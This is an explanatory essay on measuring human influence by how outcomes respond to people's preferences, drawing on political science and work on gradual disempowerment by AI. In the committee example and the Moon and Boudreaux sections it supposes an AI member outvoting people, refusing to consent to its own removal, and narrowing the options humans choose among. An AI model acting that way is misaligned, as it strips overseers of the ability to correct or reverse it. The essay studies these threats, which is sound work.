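# Responsiveness of Outcomes to Human Preferences as a Measure of Human Influence

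## Why measure influence by responsiveness

The responsiveness of outcomes to human preferences is a measure of how much influence a group of people has over what happens around them. It is how much an outcome would have differed if those people had wanted something else. The outcome could be a law, a minimum wage or the videos a website shows its users. If it would have been much the same whatever people wanted, they have little influence over it, even if they are happy with it.

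Political scientists have used versions of this measure for decades to study how closely governments follow their voters. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) became interested more recently, out of fear that humans could lose influence over society gradually, without a takeover or any clear moment when it happened. Judging whether this is happening requires a way to tell how much influence people have now and whether they used to have more.

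### Institutions that need people

Much of the discussion of that fear starts from *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper observes that large systems such as the economy, the state and culture serve people tolerably well, and gives two reasons. People control these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human participation to work, which pushes them towards what people want even when nobody is voting. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and not too angry. A firm has to offer terms that workers will accept, and even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders.

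AI that could do human work, including the thinking, would remove the need for human workers. A state that drew most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. Elections might continue as before, but the people in charge would have fewer reasons to heed voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence over the economy, culture or politics to cause losses in the others, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. They also expect AI to make each system better at pursuing its existing aims, which would widen the existing gaps between those aims and people's wishes. They expect the process to end in a loss of influence that humanity could not in practice reverse.

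Critics dispute several steps of this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume unhindered progress in AI, when society affects how technology develops. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters so much, and remarks that regular people already have little effective influence. If thezvi is right, a finding in 2036 that citizens barely influence their government would not by itself be evidence about the effect of AI. Researchers would need to compare it with a measurement from earlier years made with the same method.

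In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) report that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and they propose some of their own.

### Why counting AI use is not enough

The easiest thing to count is how much AI does, and several of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues suggest are counts of this kind. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI have become. Their political indicators include the role of AI in legal processes and policy-making, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether humans can still follow it. They would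 also track how effectively the traditional mechanisms of democracy still influence outcomes. Unlike the others, this last indicator concerns what people can bring about rather than what machines do, and it is the hardest to quantify.

Adoption figures do not show whether people have lost influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would welcome the change. Consider two programmers who both let an AI system write every line. The first decides what the program should do, tests the code and rejects it when it is wrong, and she can now build things that she could never have built alone. The second ships the code without reading it and does not know whether he could have got anything else. A count of AI-written lines would not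 distinguish between them, even though she has gained control over her work and he has lost it.

The same person can even experience both the gain and the loss, and no usage log could separate the two effects. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux, a policy researcher there, says that AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could. He also says that he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

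Other indicators measure how people respond to AI output. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the AI handles. These are better than raw adoption, but the override rate is ambiguous. A doctor who never overrides a diagnostic system may have checked every case and agreed with it, or she may have stopped checking. The forum post suggests distinguishing the two by sending the human overseer some examples that should raise an objection and checking whether they do. A reply to the post points out that this test will mostly catch failures that are easy to stage. It will miss cases where the overseer spots the problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or where the organisation hears about it but takes too long to act.

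The post also proposes backing up adoption figures with interviews and asking people whether they feel disempowered. It points out that power is of little use to people who cannot direct it. Someone holding a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, for example, is not particularly empowered. It similarly contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with one who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's exchanges with language models for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment, which it separates from deference. That distinction seems right, because a person who defers to a good accountant loses no control if the accountant would do something else on request.

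Moon and Boudreaux instead use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing among themselves. On a five-member council that votes by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition. This coalition is minimal because it would stop being decisive if anyone left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. Human influence would shrink if AI systems took seats or if fewer humans had a say. In the extreme case, a single minimal coalition would decide everything.

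A head count of who decides comes much closer to measuring influence than a count of AI use. It is easiest to apply where a decision has identifiable members, which a council has and a market or a culture mostly does not. It can also overstate human influence. Moon and Boudreaux themselves warn of "agenda control", in which AI shapes the list of options that reaches the humans. All five councillors may be human and vote freely, but on a list from which AI has already removed the option most of them would have chosen.

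### The proposal, and a town library

Responsiveness starts with the outcome instead. The proposal is to measure a group's influence over an outcome by how far that outcome would change if the group's preferences changed. For the two programmers, this means asking what would happen to the software if each of them wanted different software. Hers would change, but his would not, or not in any way he chose. For the councillors, it means asking whether wanting something different would lead to a different decision, or whether the list of options would prevent that.

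Suppose a town must decide how much to spend on its public library each year. The residents will disagree, so let their *preference* be the median amount they want the town to spend. The *outcome* is the amount the town actually spends.

In two imaginary towns of the same size, Stillwater and Lowtide, the residents want the library to have $400,000 a year. Stillwater's library has an endowment that happens to pay exactly that amount, and its terms forbid the council to add to it or take from it. Lowtide's council finds out every year what the residents want, subtracts $100,000 for the roads, and spends the rest on the library. The table gives each town's library budget for three different amounts the residents might want.

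| What residents want | Stillwater spends | Lowtide spends |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| $400,000 (the wish at present) | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| $500,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

*Congruence* is whether an outcome matches what most people want, whatever produced the match. At present Stillwater's budget matches what most residents want and Lowtide's does not, so Stillwater's residents are better served. *Responsiveness* is how much outcomes differ when preferences differ. Lowtide's residents have more influence because a $100,000 change in what they want moves their budget by $100,000, while the same change in Stillwater has no effect on the budget.

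A person could sensibly prefer to live in Stillwater, so why should influence matter apart from getting what one wants? One reason is that wants change. If the residents of both towns came to want $600,000, Stillwater would fall $200,000 short and Lowtide still only $100,000. Until then, a satisfaction survey in Stillwater would find nothing wrong. The argument about gradual disempowerment raises the same worry on a larger scale. Institutions that no longer depended on people might go on for years doing roughly what people wanted, out of habit or because the machines running them had learned what people wanted in the past. Congruence would stay high, and people would discover the loss of influence only when they wanted a change and could not get it.

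Political scientists have met the same distinction in their own data. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, writes *Y* for what a legislator does and *Y*\* for what the constituents would like done. Congruence then depends on the distance between *Y* and *Y*\*: the smaller the distance, the greater the congruence. Responsiveness is the slope β in the equation

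*Y* = α + β*Y*\* + *e*,

where α is a constant and *e* stands for everything else that affects the outcome. If legislators ignore their constituents, β is zero. Stillwater's budget fits this equation with α = $400,000 and β = 0, and Lowtide's with α = −$100,000 and β = 1. Since the slope leaves out the constant, it cannot tell anyone how far the budget lies from what residents want.

Matsusaka's minimum wage example shows that a response can even make things worse. Two places, A and B, both have a minimum wage of $11. In A, people used to want $10 and now want $11, so the government gets the wage exactly right by not responding. In B, people used to want $8 and now want $9, and the government raises the wage to $12. B's government has responded dollar for dollar, but the wage is $3 above what people want.

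Actual votes support his argument. Matsusaka collected 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 American laws that citizens later challenged in a referendum, and compared each legislator's vote with the district's vote on the same law. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin-tossing. But when he compared groups of legislators, such as men with women or upper with lower chambers, the more responsive group was sometimes more congruent, sometimes less congruent, and sometimes no different. He concludes that responsiveness should not be used as a substitute for congruence, and asks what it is supposed to measure if not the match between votes and wishes.

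Responsiveness is a reasonable measure of influence. Matsusaka wants to know how well legislators mirror their constituents, and his advice is sound for that purpose. Someone who wants to know whether constituents can change what their legislators do needs something like the slope. His example still shows a limitation, because the people of B can push the wage up and down but seem unable to choose its level, so their influence is rather limited.

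There are real cases like Lowtide. In *Responsiveness without Representation*, Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019) estimated the minimum wage that residents of each US state wanted and compared it with the legal minimum. States whose residents wanted a higher minimum wage tended to have one. But in every state the legal minimum was lower than residents wanted, by about two dollars on average. The gap was substantially smaller in states where citizens can pass laws directly by popular vote.

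### Changing the wish and nothing else

A slope across states or towns can appear even when preferences have no effect on outcomes, so it is not quite the measure proposed. Suppose a new factory makes a town richer. Tax revenue rises, so the council spends more on everything, including the library. The residents also feel richer and come to want a better library. A comparison of this town with its neighbours would show budgets rising with wishes, even if councillors never consulted residents. Testing whether the wishes affected the budget requires an *intervention*, a change made to one variable from outside, so that what follows can be attributed to that change. For example, a campaign about children's reading might raise the sum that residents want spent on the library without affecting the town's income. If the budget then rose, that would be evidence that the residents' wishes had influenced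 it.

The same thinking carries over to AI systems. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a function *f*. It takes an input *X*, such as a user's question, together with the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of everyone with a stake in the answer, and it returns an output *Y*. In their example, a chatbot helps school pupils to find university courses, and the stakeholders include education authorities, parents' associations and the universities themselves, each of which wants its own concerns to appear in the answers. The system may simply ignore them, in which case

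*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *f*(*X*),

and the preferences drop out. Such a system treats all its stakeholders equally, as Bachmann and colleagues note, and gives none of them any say. It is Stillwater in symbols, and an answer that pleased every parent would not alter that.

Many AI systems behave randomly to some degree, and the model used by Bachmann and colleagues allows for this. The chatbot may give different answers to the same question even if it ignores everyone's preferences, so variation is evidence of responsiveness only if the answers vary with those preferences. Bachmann and colleagues also exclude the company that controls the system from the list of stakeholders, because the company decides what *f* is. A chatbot might follow only its owner's wishes, so a figure for human influence means little unless we know which humans it covers. The source of their preferences matters too,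 because a system that can shape what people want may appear to follow their preferences when it is changing them.

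## Influence as the effect of changing preferences

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined the power of one actor, A, over another, B, as how far A can change what B does. Suppose a man stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they would do anyway. A policeman then orders traffic to turn when most of it would have gone straight on, and it turns. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only his order changes what they do.

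To turn this into a number, Dahl compared two probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability that B does so if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

In his example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so *M* is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in 100, so *M* is 0.98. *M* can also be negative. Suppose a father asks his son to mow the lawn, and the son goes swimming when he would otherwise have stayed at home. The father has affected his son, but not in the way he hoped.

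For A to have power over B, Dahl required A's action to come before B's response and some connection to exist between them. He deliberately avoided asking whether power is a kind of causation, but he faced the question again when he applied the measure. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by comparing how often the Senate passed measures a senator favoured with how often it passed ones the senator opposed. They had no good record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. A senator with no views of his own who always guessed the majority's vote correctly and voted with it would rank first. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon and pointed out that he has no power over the Senate, which has power over him.

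### From actions to preferences

*M* also requires A to act. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that this requirement and the need for a demonstrable connection exclude influence through anticipated reactions. If B expects A to be angry and gives way in advance, A never has to act. By 1975 Nagel had replaced Dahl's actions with preferences, defining influence as "a causal relation between the preferences of an actor" and the outcome those preferences concern. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts this definition for the study of lobbying.

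Dür's example is European farm policy. The European Commission, which drafts the laws, probably considers how the farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform. The lobbies then find little to object to, so they do little that a researcher could observe. A researcher who compares outcomes with and without lobbying might conclude that the lobbies have no influence. Under Nagel's definition, the researcher would instead compare the actual proposal with the one the Commission would have made if farmers had wanted something else.

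A person can have influence in this sense without having a preference. Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank whenever he likes. The banker fears for his job and adopts whatever monetary policy he thinks the autocrat wants, but the autocrat finds the subject dull and has no opinion about it. Ingham argues that the autocrat still controls monetary policy because, if he formed a preference, he would make it known and the banker would obey. The autocrat must be capable of forming a preference, so he would have no such control if he were in a coma. By the same reasoning, a poll finding that most voters had no view on interest rates would not show that they lacked influence over those rates.

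### What the formula leaves open

The notation of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, gives Nagel's definition a compact form. The influence of a preference *P* on an outcome *Y* is

E[*Y* | do(*P* = *p*′)] − E[*Y* | do(*P* = *p*)].

Here *p* and *p*′ are two things people might want, and E is the average outcome, if chance plays a part. do(*P* = *p*) means that an intervention sets the preference to *p*, whatever would normally have determined it. For Stillwater's library budget, the difference is always zero. The town's residents have only what the political theorist Brian Barry called luck, which is the probability of getting what you want without trying, according to *Power and Luck* (2012).

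If *Y* is 1 when something happens and 0 when it does not, its average is a probability, and the formula becomes Dahl's *M* with wishes in place of actions. With the "do", the chameleon no longer ranks at the top, because changing what he privately wanted would alter neither his own vote nor the Senate's.

Anyone who wants a number from the formula must still decide whose preferences to change. They could be those of one resident, of all tenants or of the whole town. A group's wishes also need combining, and there may be no sensible way to do it. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, describes a country that can escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. The citizens fall into three groups, any two of which make a majority:

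| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | escalate | end | carry on |
| Doves | end | carry on | escalate |
| Centrists | carry on | escalate | end |

One majority prefers escalating the war to ending it, another prefers ending it to continuing it at its current level, and a third majority prefers continuing at that level to escalating. Whatever the government does, most citizens would prefer another option. No value of *P* therefore represents what the majority wants, although a researcher could still ask what would happen if the citizens who favor ending the war changed their minds.

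The choice of outcome matters just as much, because influence over a decision may not extend to its results. Ingham describes a man who has full control of his investments but knows nothing about finance, so a self-serving adviser talks him into bad ones. He controls his portfolio but not when he can afford to retire. Voters with false beliefs about economic policy may likewise control the policy but not the unemployment rate. Measured influence can also depend on which stage of a decision a researcher studies. Dür points out that a European law may pass with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had already shaped the draft. The groups then seem to have no influence if *Y* is the set of changes made to the draft, even though they may have a great deal if *Y* is the final text.

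Influence also depends on how much preferences change. Suppose a council sets its library budget by rounding the amount residents want to the nearest $100,000. If residents who wanted $400,000 come to want $410,000, the budget stays the same. A neighbouring council gives its residents exactly the library budget they want, but only within the limits of $390,000 and $410,000 set by state law. For a small change within those limits, the neighbouring town's residents have complete influence and the first town's have none. For a large change, the first town's residents have more influence, because they can move the budget to $200,000 or $900,000, while their neighbours can move theirs only within a $20,000 range.

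The effect of a small change in preferences and the full range of reachable outcomes are different quantities and cannot substitute for each other. A regression slope usually comes closer to the effect of a small change, because real preferences seldom change much. Ingham's definition of popular control concerns the range. Under that definition, the people control policy in an area if whichever policy they collectively wanted would become law. Information theory can quantify the range by treating the path from preferences to outcomes as a channel with a certain capacity.

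A large effect may also be unwelcome. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, constructs a case with two citizens and three possible policies, *x*, *y* and *z*. The government must respect any principle that both citizens accept, but otherwise follows its own preferences, ranking *z* first, then *x*, then *y*. At first both citizens accept a principle that rules out *z*, so the government chooses *x*. The second citizen also holds a principle that permits only *y*, but the first citizen does not share it. She then gives up both principles and decides that only *x*, the current policy, is acceptable. Because the citizens no longer share the principle against *z*, the government switches to *z*. Her change of mind affected policy, but she would have been better off if the government had not responded to it. Under a measure that ignored the direction of the effect, this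 would count as influence.

A more practical difficulty is deciding when to measure the effect. A council that sets its budget once a year may take months to respond to a change in what residents want, and some governments change course only after an election. A researcher who measures too soon will underestimate influence, but one who waits several years will find it hard to separate the effect of the original change from the effects of everything else that has happened since, including further changes in preferences.

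The effect of changing a preference also depends on what else is held fixed. Suppose environmental groups come to want a stricter pollution rule and lobby for it, but industry lobbies harder in response and the rule stays the same. The groups' new preference has no effect if industry's effort is allowed to change, but the effect may be large if that effort is held constant. Dür warns that a group that fails to move a policy may still have prevented a worse one. Both estimates are useful, but the one that allows for industry's response is closer to what the groups would experience.

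With so many choices open, two influence figures often can't be compared. Dahl could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The local police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer unless someone had a reason to treat the two situations as comparable. Dahl ended his paper by answering an imagined critic, who argues that the data will rarely exist and that researchers should give up the general concept and keep their practical measures. He replied that the concept helps researchers see how each practical measure is defective. The formula also seems best used to find the defects in practical measures, since nobody can set a population's preferences.

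### A committee with an AI member

The effect of changing preferences depends heavily on whether one person's preferences change or everyone's do. In a committee of five that decides proposals by majority vote, a member is *pivotal* if changing her vote would change the result, given how the others vote. If the other four each vote by coin toss, she is pivotal when they split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible cases. The formula gives the same answer. A proposal passes with probability 11/16 if she wants it and 5/16 if she does not, a difference of 6/16.

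Now the committee gains an AI member with three votes, so there are eight votes and a proposal needs five. A person is pivotal when the other members cast exactly four yes votes. This happens in four ways if the AI and one other person vote yes, and in one way if the AI votes no and the other four people vote yes. Each person's chance of being pivotal is therefore 5/32, less than half what it was. The AI is pivotal when two, three or four of the people vote yes, which happens in 25 of 32 cases. The AI therefore has five times as much influence as a person, with only three times as many votes.

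Yet the five people still decide the result when they all agree. A proposal they all want gets five votes and passes without the AI, and one they all oppose gets at most three and fails. Changing all five preferences together therefore always changes the result, as it did before the AI joined. The next table gives the AI more votes while keeping majority rule.

| AI's votes | Votes needed | Influence of one person | Influence of the AI | Influence of all five people together |
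|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 12/32 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 5/32 | 25/32 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 2/32 | 30/32 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 1/32 | 31/32 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The collective figure stays at its maximum until the AI has five votes, by which time a single person has almost no influence left, so it would be a poor early warning. It also describes a group whose members all vote the same way, but five people voting at random are unanimous only one time in 16. When they disagree, an AI with three votes matters a great deal. If everyone votes at random, the result goes against the majority of the people in 25 cases out of 64, which could never happen without the AI.

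A different weakness of the individual figure is that it falls whenever a committee grows. In a majority vote among 101 people, each person's vote decides the outcome about 8 percent of the time if the others vote at random. Yet humans as a group do not lose influence when more of them vote. A low individual figure could therefore mean either that an AI has taken influence from people or that people are sharing it with one another.

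These figures also depend heavily on the assumption of random voting. If the AI always votes yes, a proposal needs only two people, and each person is pivotal with probability 4/16. If it always votes no, all five must vote yes, and the probability drops to 1/16. A real AI member might be predictable, or might vote with some people more than others, and an estimate would have to allow for that.

Other measures of voting power give different results for the same committee. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) compared five formal definitions using three voters who have equal chances to influence the result and no chance to influence one another. Each voter has zero power on Dahl's measure, which concerns power over other people, and one third on Shapley and Shubik's, which concerns power over outcomes. Shapley and Shubik imagine the members voting in every possible order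 and count how often each member's vote completes a winning total. In the original committee, the AI with three votes has a share of 1/2 by this count and each person has 1/10, so the people's combined share has fallen from the whole to a half.

The Shapley–Shubik shares always add up to one, so, as Riker observed, power on this measure can pass from one member to another but never disappear. This makes the measure convenient for tracking a transfer of power from people to machines. However, it cannot detect cases where people lose influence and nobody gains it, as might happen if an institution stopped responding to anyone.

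### Many majorities in control at once

In a large society, one person's influence is tiny, and people almost never all agree. There are many majorities between the individual and the whole people, and Ingham argues in *Rule by Multiple Majorities* that several overlapping ones can have control at the same time. In the original committee, Anna, Ben and Carla can pass anything they agree on, and so can Carla, David and Ella. Neither group can block the other, because Carla would have to vote both for and against the same proposal. Any two majorities of the same voters must share at least one member, as *Complexities of Majority Voting* notes, so each can have control without taking it from the others.

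This kind of control means that a majority would get its way if its members agreed and acted together. It does not require one "will of the people", so it is still possible in cases like the war, where no option satisfies a stable majority. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham, 2016) gives a formal version, using a model in which politicians only redistribute resources. Majorities can control the politicians in this model even though no division of the resources beats every other in a majority vote.

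Adding the AI to the committee removes most of this control. Without it, any of the 16 groups of three, four or five people can pass whatever the group agrees on. Once the AI has three votes, only the group of all five can do so. Four people can still block a proposal, but they need the AI or the fifth person to pass one. The table's collective figure of 1 does not reflect the other 15 groups' loss.

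The coalition metrics proposed by Moon and Boudreaux do detect it, some better than others. Before the AI joins, there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, each with three people. Afterwards there are eleven, ten with the AI and two people and one with all five people. The smallest coalition still has three members, so the minimal-size metric barely changes. The composition changes drastically, since only one of the eleven is entirely human. The distribution also changes, because the AI belongs to ten of the eleven and each person to only five.

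Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military action and critical infrastructure. The level of this minimum matters. In the committee, a minimum of two people would allow the AI and two people to overrule the other three, which a minimum of three would prevent.

They also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making after losing it. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives several reasons they might fail: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. In the committee, five people who agreed could still vote to expel an AI with three or four votes. They could not expel an AI with five votes without its consent, although it could not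 yet pass anything alone. So people lose the ability to reverse the change one step before the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

Counting coalitions works less well when people choose officials and the officials choose policy. Ingham compares such voters to a taxi passenger. The driver directly controls the car, but the passenger has indirect control if the driver would take him wherever he wanted to go. Whether the driver would do so depends on the driver, not on who sits where. Ingham also imagines a country where voters can remove any official, but every candidate comes from one privileged class and holds the same views on policy. Every majority there is decisive over who holds office, but none has any influence over policy. RAND researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.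 To detect a case like this, auditors would have to determine what policy would have been if voters had wanted something else, as well as who cast the votes.

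## Cases where responsiveness and influence come apart

### Luck

Some people get what they want without having any influence. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, describes a slave whose preferences always match his master's. The slave always gets his way, but he would not if he wanted something his master did not. The formula assigns him zero influence, which seems right.

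Most real cases mix luck with influence. Barry separated the two by defining luck as a person's chance of getting what they want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the amount by which trying raises that chance. Suppose a bill that a business group favours has an 80 percent chance of passing if the group does nothing and a 90 percent chance if it lobbies. A tenants' union favours another bill, which has a 10 percent chance without lobbying and a 50 percent chance with it. If both lobby, the business group is much more likely to succeed, but lobbying raises the union's chance by 40 percentage points and the business group's by only 10.

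In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) compared what the European Parliament wanted with what it got, and asked whether a match came from the Parliament's own power or from luck, meaning that others in the EU held similar views. They found that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that requires its consent, but had also been lucky.

An actor's decisiveness depends on what everyone else wants. The business group's lobbying adds little partly because many legislators already agree with it. Barry therefore measured power by how much opposition an actor can overcome. The pivotal probabilities for the five-member committee come close to Barry's measure because they average over every way the other members might vote.

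Groups that are lucky all the time are harder cases. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky". Governments that face elections every few years dare not abandon capitalism, so business owners get what they want without acting. To test whether they also have power, Dowding looks at what happens when someone challenges their interests. If they can respond, they are powerful as well as lucky.

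Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund reject this account in *Power and Luck*. They argue that business owners constrain politicians simply by running their businesses, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how the economy does. They also argue that calling a lasting advantage "luck" leaves it unexplained. Scandinavian countries distribute income and provide welfare differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests to Lukes and Haglund that political choices determine how much power capitalists have.

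Under Nagel's definition, as Lukes and Haglund argue, people can have influence without trying to, because the definition depends on their preferences and not on their efforts. For example, business owners have influence if the government would adopt a different tax policy once they came to want it, for fear of losing investment, even if they never contact the government. Lukes and Haglund also think that investors exercise power when their decisions put people they don't know out of work, even if they never think about those people. Nagel's definition leaves this power out, because the investors may have no preference about those jobs. Lukes and Haglund accept that including it makes comparisons of two actors' power controversial, since a researcher must judge whose effects on people's interests matter more.

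### Backup causes

Suppose Lowtide's residents persuade their council to open the library on Sundays. The state was about to order Sunday opening and dropped the plan only because the council acted first, so the library would have opened on Sundays even if the residents had opposed it. Because the outcome would have been the same whatever the residents preferred, the formula assigns them zero influence, even though they brought it about.

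According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), forty years of debate have cast doubt on every simple attempt to define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but she still seems to be the one who broke it.

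Halpern describes a repair, developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that holds some facts fixed while changing the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw fails this test. In Lowtide, the fact to hold fixed is that the state never issued its order. With neither the order nor the residents' wish, the library would have stayed closed on Sundays, so their wish was a cause of its opening.

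The answer depends on how someone models the situation. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, Billy's throw also counts as a cause. To rule it out, the model must record whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it directs the argument to which model better describes the world. It is a drawback for a measure of influence, since two researchers who agree on what happened could still report different results.

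Voting raises a similar problem without any hidden backup. If three people vote unanimously under majority rule, none of them could have changed the result alone. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, argue that each voter still helped cause it. To measure how much, they consider the three 2–1 votes that could result if one voter switched sides. The outcome is the same in all three, and each person is decisive in two of them, so each gets a score of 2/3 for the unanimous vote. Averaged over all eight ways three people can vote, each voter's score is also 2/3, compared with 1/2 under the usual measure, the probability of being pivotal.

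Halpern describes a different score, 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed to make a person's vote decisive. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before a voter's vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For the 3–0 vote, Halpern's score is 1/2 and Abizadeh and Vetta's is 2/3. The facts of the vote don't determine which score is better.

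Both scores describe how much people contributed to an outcome, not whether they could have had a different one. Lowtide's residents deserve credit for Sunday opening, but they could not have kept the library closed. The formula's zero is more useful to someone worried about people losing control, but it applies only to the comparison between opening on Sundays and staying closed. If the state would have required only two hours on Sundays and the council agreed to the six that residents wanted, their wishes added four hours a week. A researcher should therefore compare several preferences people might have had before concluding that they had no influence.

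### The benevolent ruler

A ruler might find out every year what the public wants and do it, even though no law requires this and nobody could force him to continue. The slope of policy on public preferences would be 1, as high as in any democracy that follows its voters exactly, but most people would hesitate to say that this public governs itself.

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why in terms of *domination*, or being subject to someone else's power to interfere more or less at will. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he compares a free choice to a set of open doors. If a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he liked, a person who walks through does so only because he lets her. A slave with a kindly master and an employee whose indulgent boss could fire her at will are in the same position. On this view, the ruler's subjects are not free even if he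 never disappoints them.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) distinguishes between limits that a constitution forces on officials and limits that officials merely choose to respect. He considers voluntary limits inadequate because officials could abandon them. A state that can impose whatever laws it likes, regardless of what citizens think, dominates them even if it treats them all alike. Citizens need ways to choose officials and to challenge their decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

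Critics reply that freedom depends on how reliably people can do as they wish. Goldwater explains that the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think unfreedom depends on how probable interference is, and deny that it is tied so closely to the form of government. *Being Free, Feeling Free* presents the related objection that if the mere possibility of interference took away freedom, nobody would be free, since a rogue police officer or a mugger could always interfere.

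Suppose the benevolent ruler has a 1 percent chance each year of permanently ceasing to listen to the public, and an elected government has a 5 percent chance each year of being replaced by one that ignores voters. After ten years, the chance that the public is still being listened to is about 90 percent under the ruler and about 60 percent under the elected government. Someone who cares only about reliability should prefer the ruler. Pettit would not, because the ruler's subjects depend on his goodwill throughout.

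Pettit can answer the objection about muggers. He requires only enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Domination also comes in degrees, and it falls when interference becomes difficult or dangerous for the person who might attempt it. A mugger who risks prison therefore dominates less than a master whom no court would punish. Boccacci (2023) takes a middle position in *Domination and Freedom*, holding that a benevolent master reduces the quality of a slave's freedom but not its quantity.

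The formula can accommodate Pettit's concern if it also sets what the ruler wants. Let *R* stand for the ruler's own wishes and *r* for a wish to ignore the public. The public's influence under an unwilling ruler is then

E[*Y* | do(*P* = *p*′), do(*R* = *r*)] − E[*Y* | do(*P* = *p*), do(*R* = *r*)].

This is zero for the benevolent ruler, because only his goodwill connects policy to what people want. Ingham's central banker, by contrast, obeys the autocrat for fear of dismissal, so the autocrat keeps his influence even if the banker's own views change. Dowding's definition of power has a similar effect, since it is based on how likely people are to get what they want as everyone else's preferences vary.

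Evidence for this version is hard to get, because a ruler who always wants to please the public never shows what he would do if he didn't. Researchers can look for decisions on which officials are known to have disagreed with the public, and check who prevailed. They must also decide how much hostility to assume, since no constitution would help if every official, soldier and judge wanted to ignore the public.

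### Agenda control

People can also have complete influence over a choice that someone else has narrowed. Suppose Lowtide's residents vote on the library budget, but the council writes the ballot and offers only $300,000 and $400,000. The majority decides between them, so a researcher who asks residents only about those two amounts will find full influence. But the budget would be $400,000 whether most residents wanted $600,000 or $900,000.

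The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this problem famous in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which objected that researchers such as Dahl studied who prevailed when a decision came up but overlooked the power to keep issues from coming up. Pettit also counts agenda-setting as interference with a choice, because it removes an option just as force does. Moon and Boudreaux worry about a version of this problem in which AI systems draw up the list of options for human decision-makers.

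Controlling the agenda can even increase the slope. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which officials propose one budget and voters can only accept or reject it. Suppose Lowtide's library gets just $100,000 if residents vote no, and residents vote for whichever amount is closer to what they want. Residents who want $300,000 will accept anything up to $500,000, because $500,000 is no further from $300,000 than $100,000 is. A council that wants the largest possible budget will therefore propose $500,000. If residents come to want $400,000, it can propose $700,000. The budget rises by two dollars for every extra dollar residents want, but the council gets all the benefit of writing the proposal.

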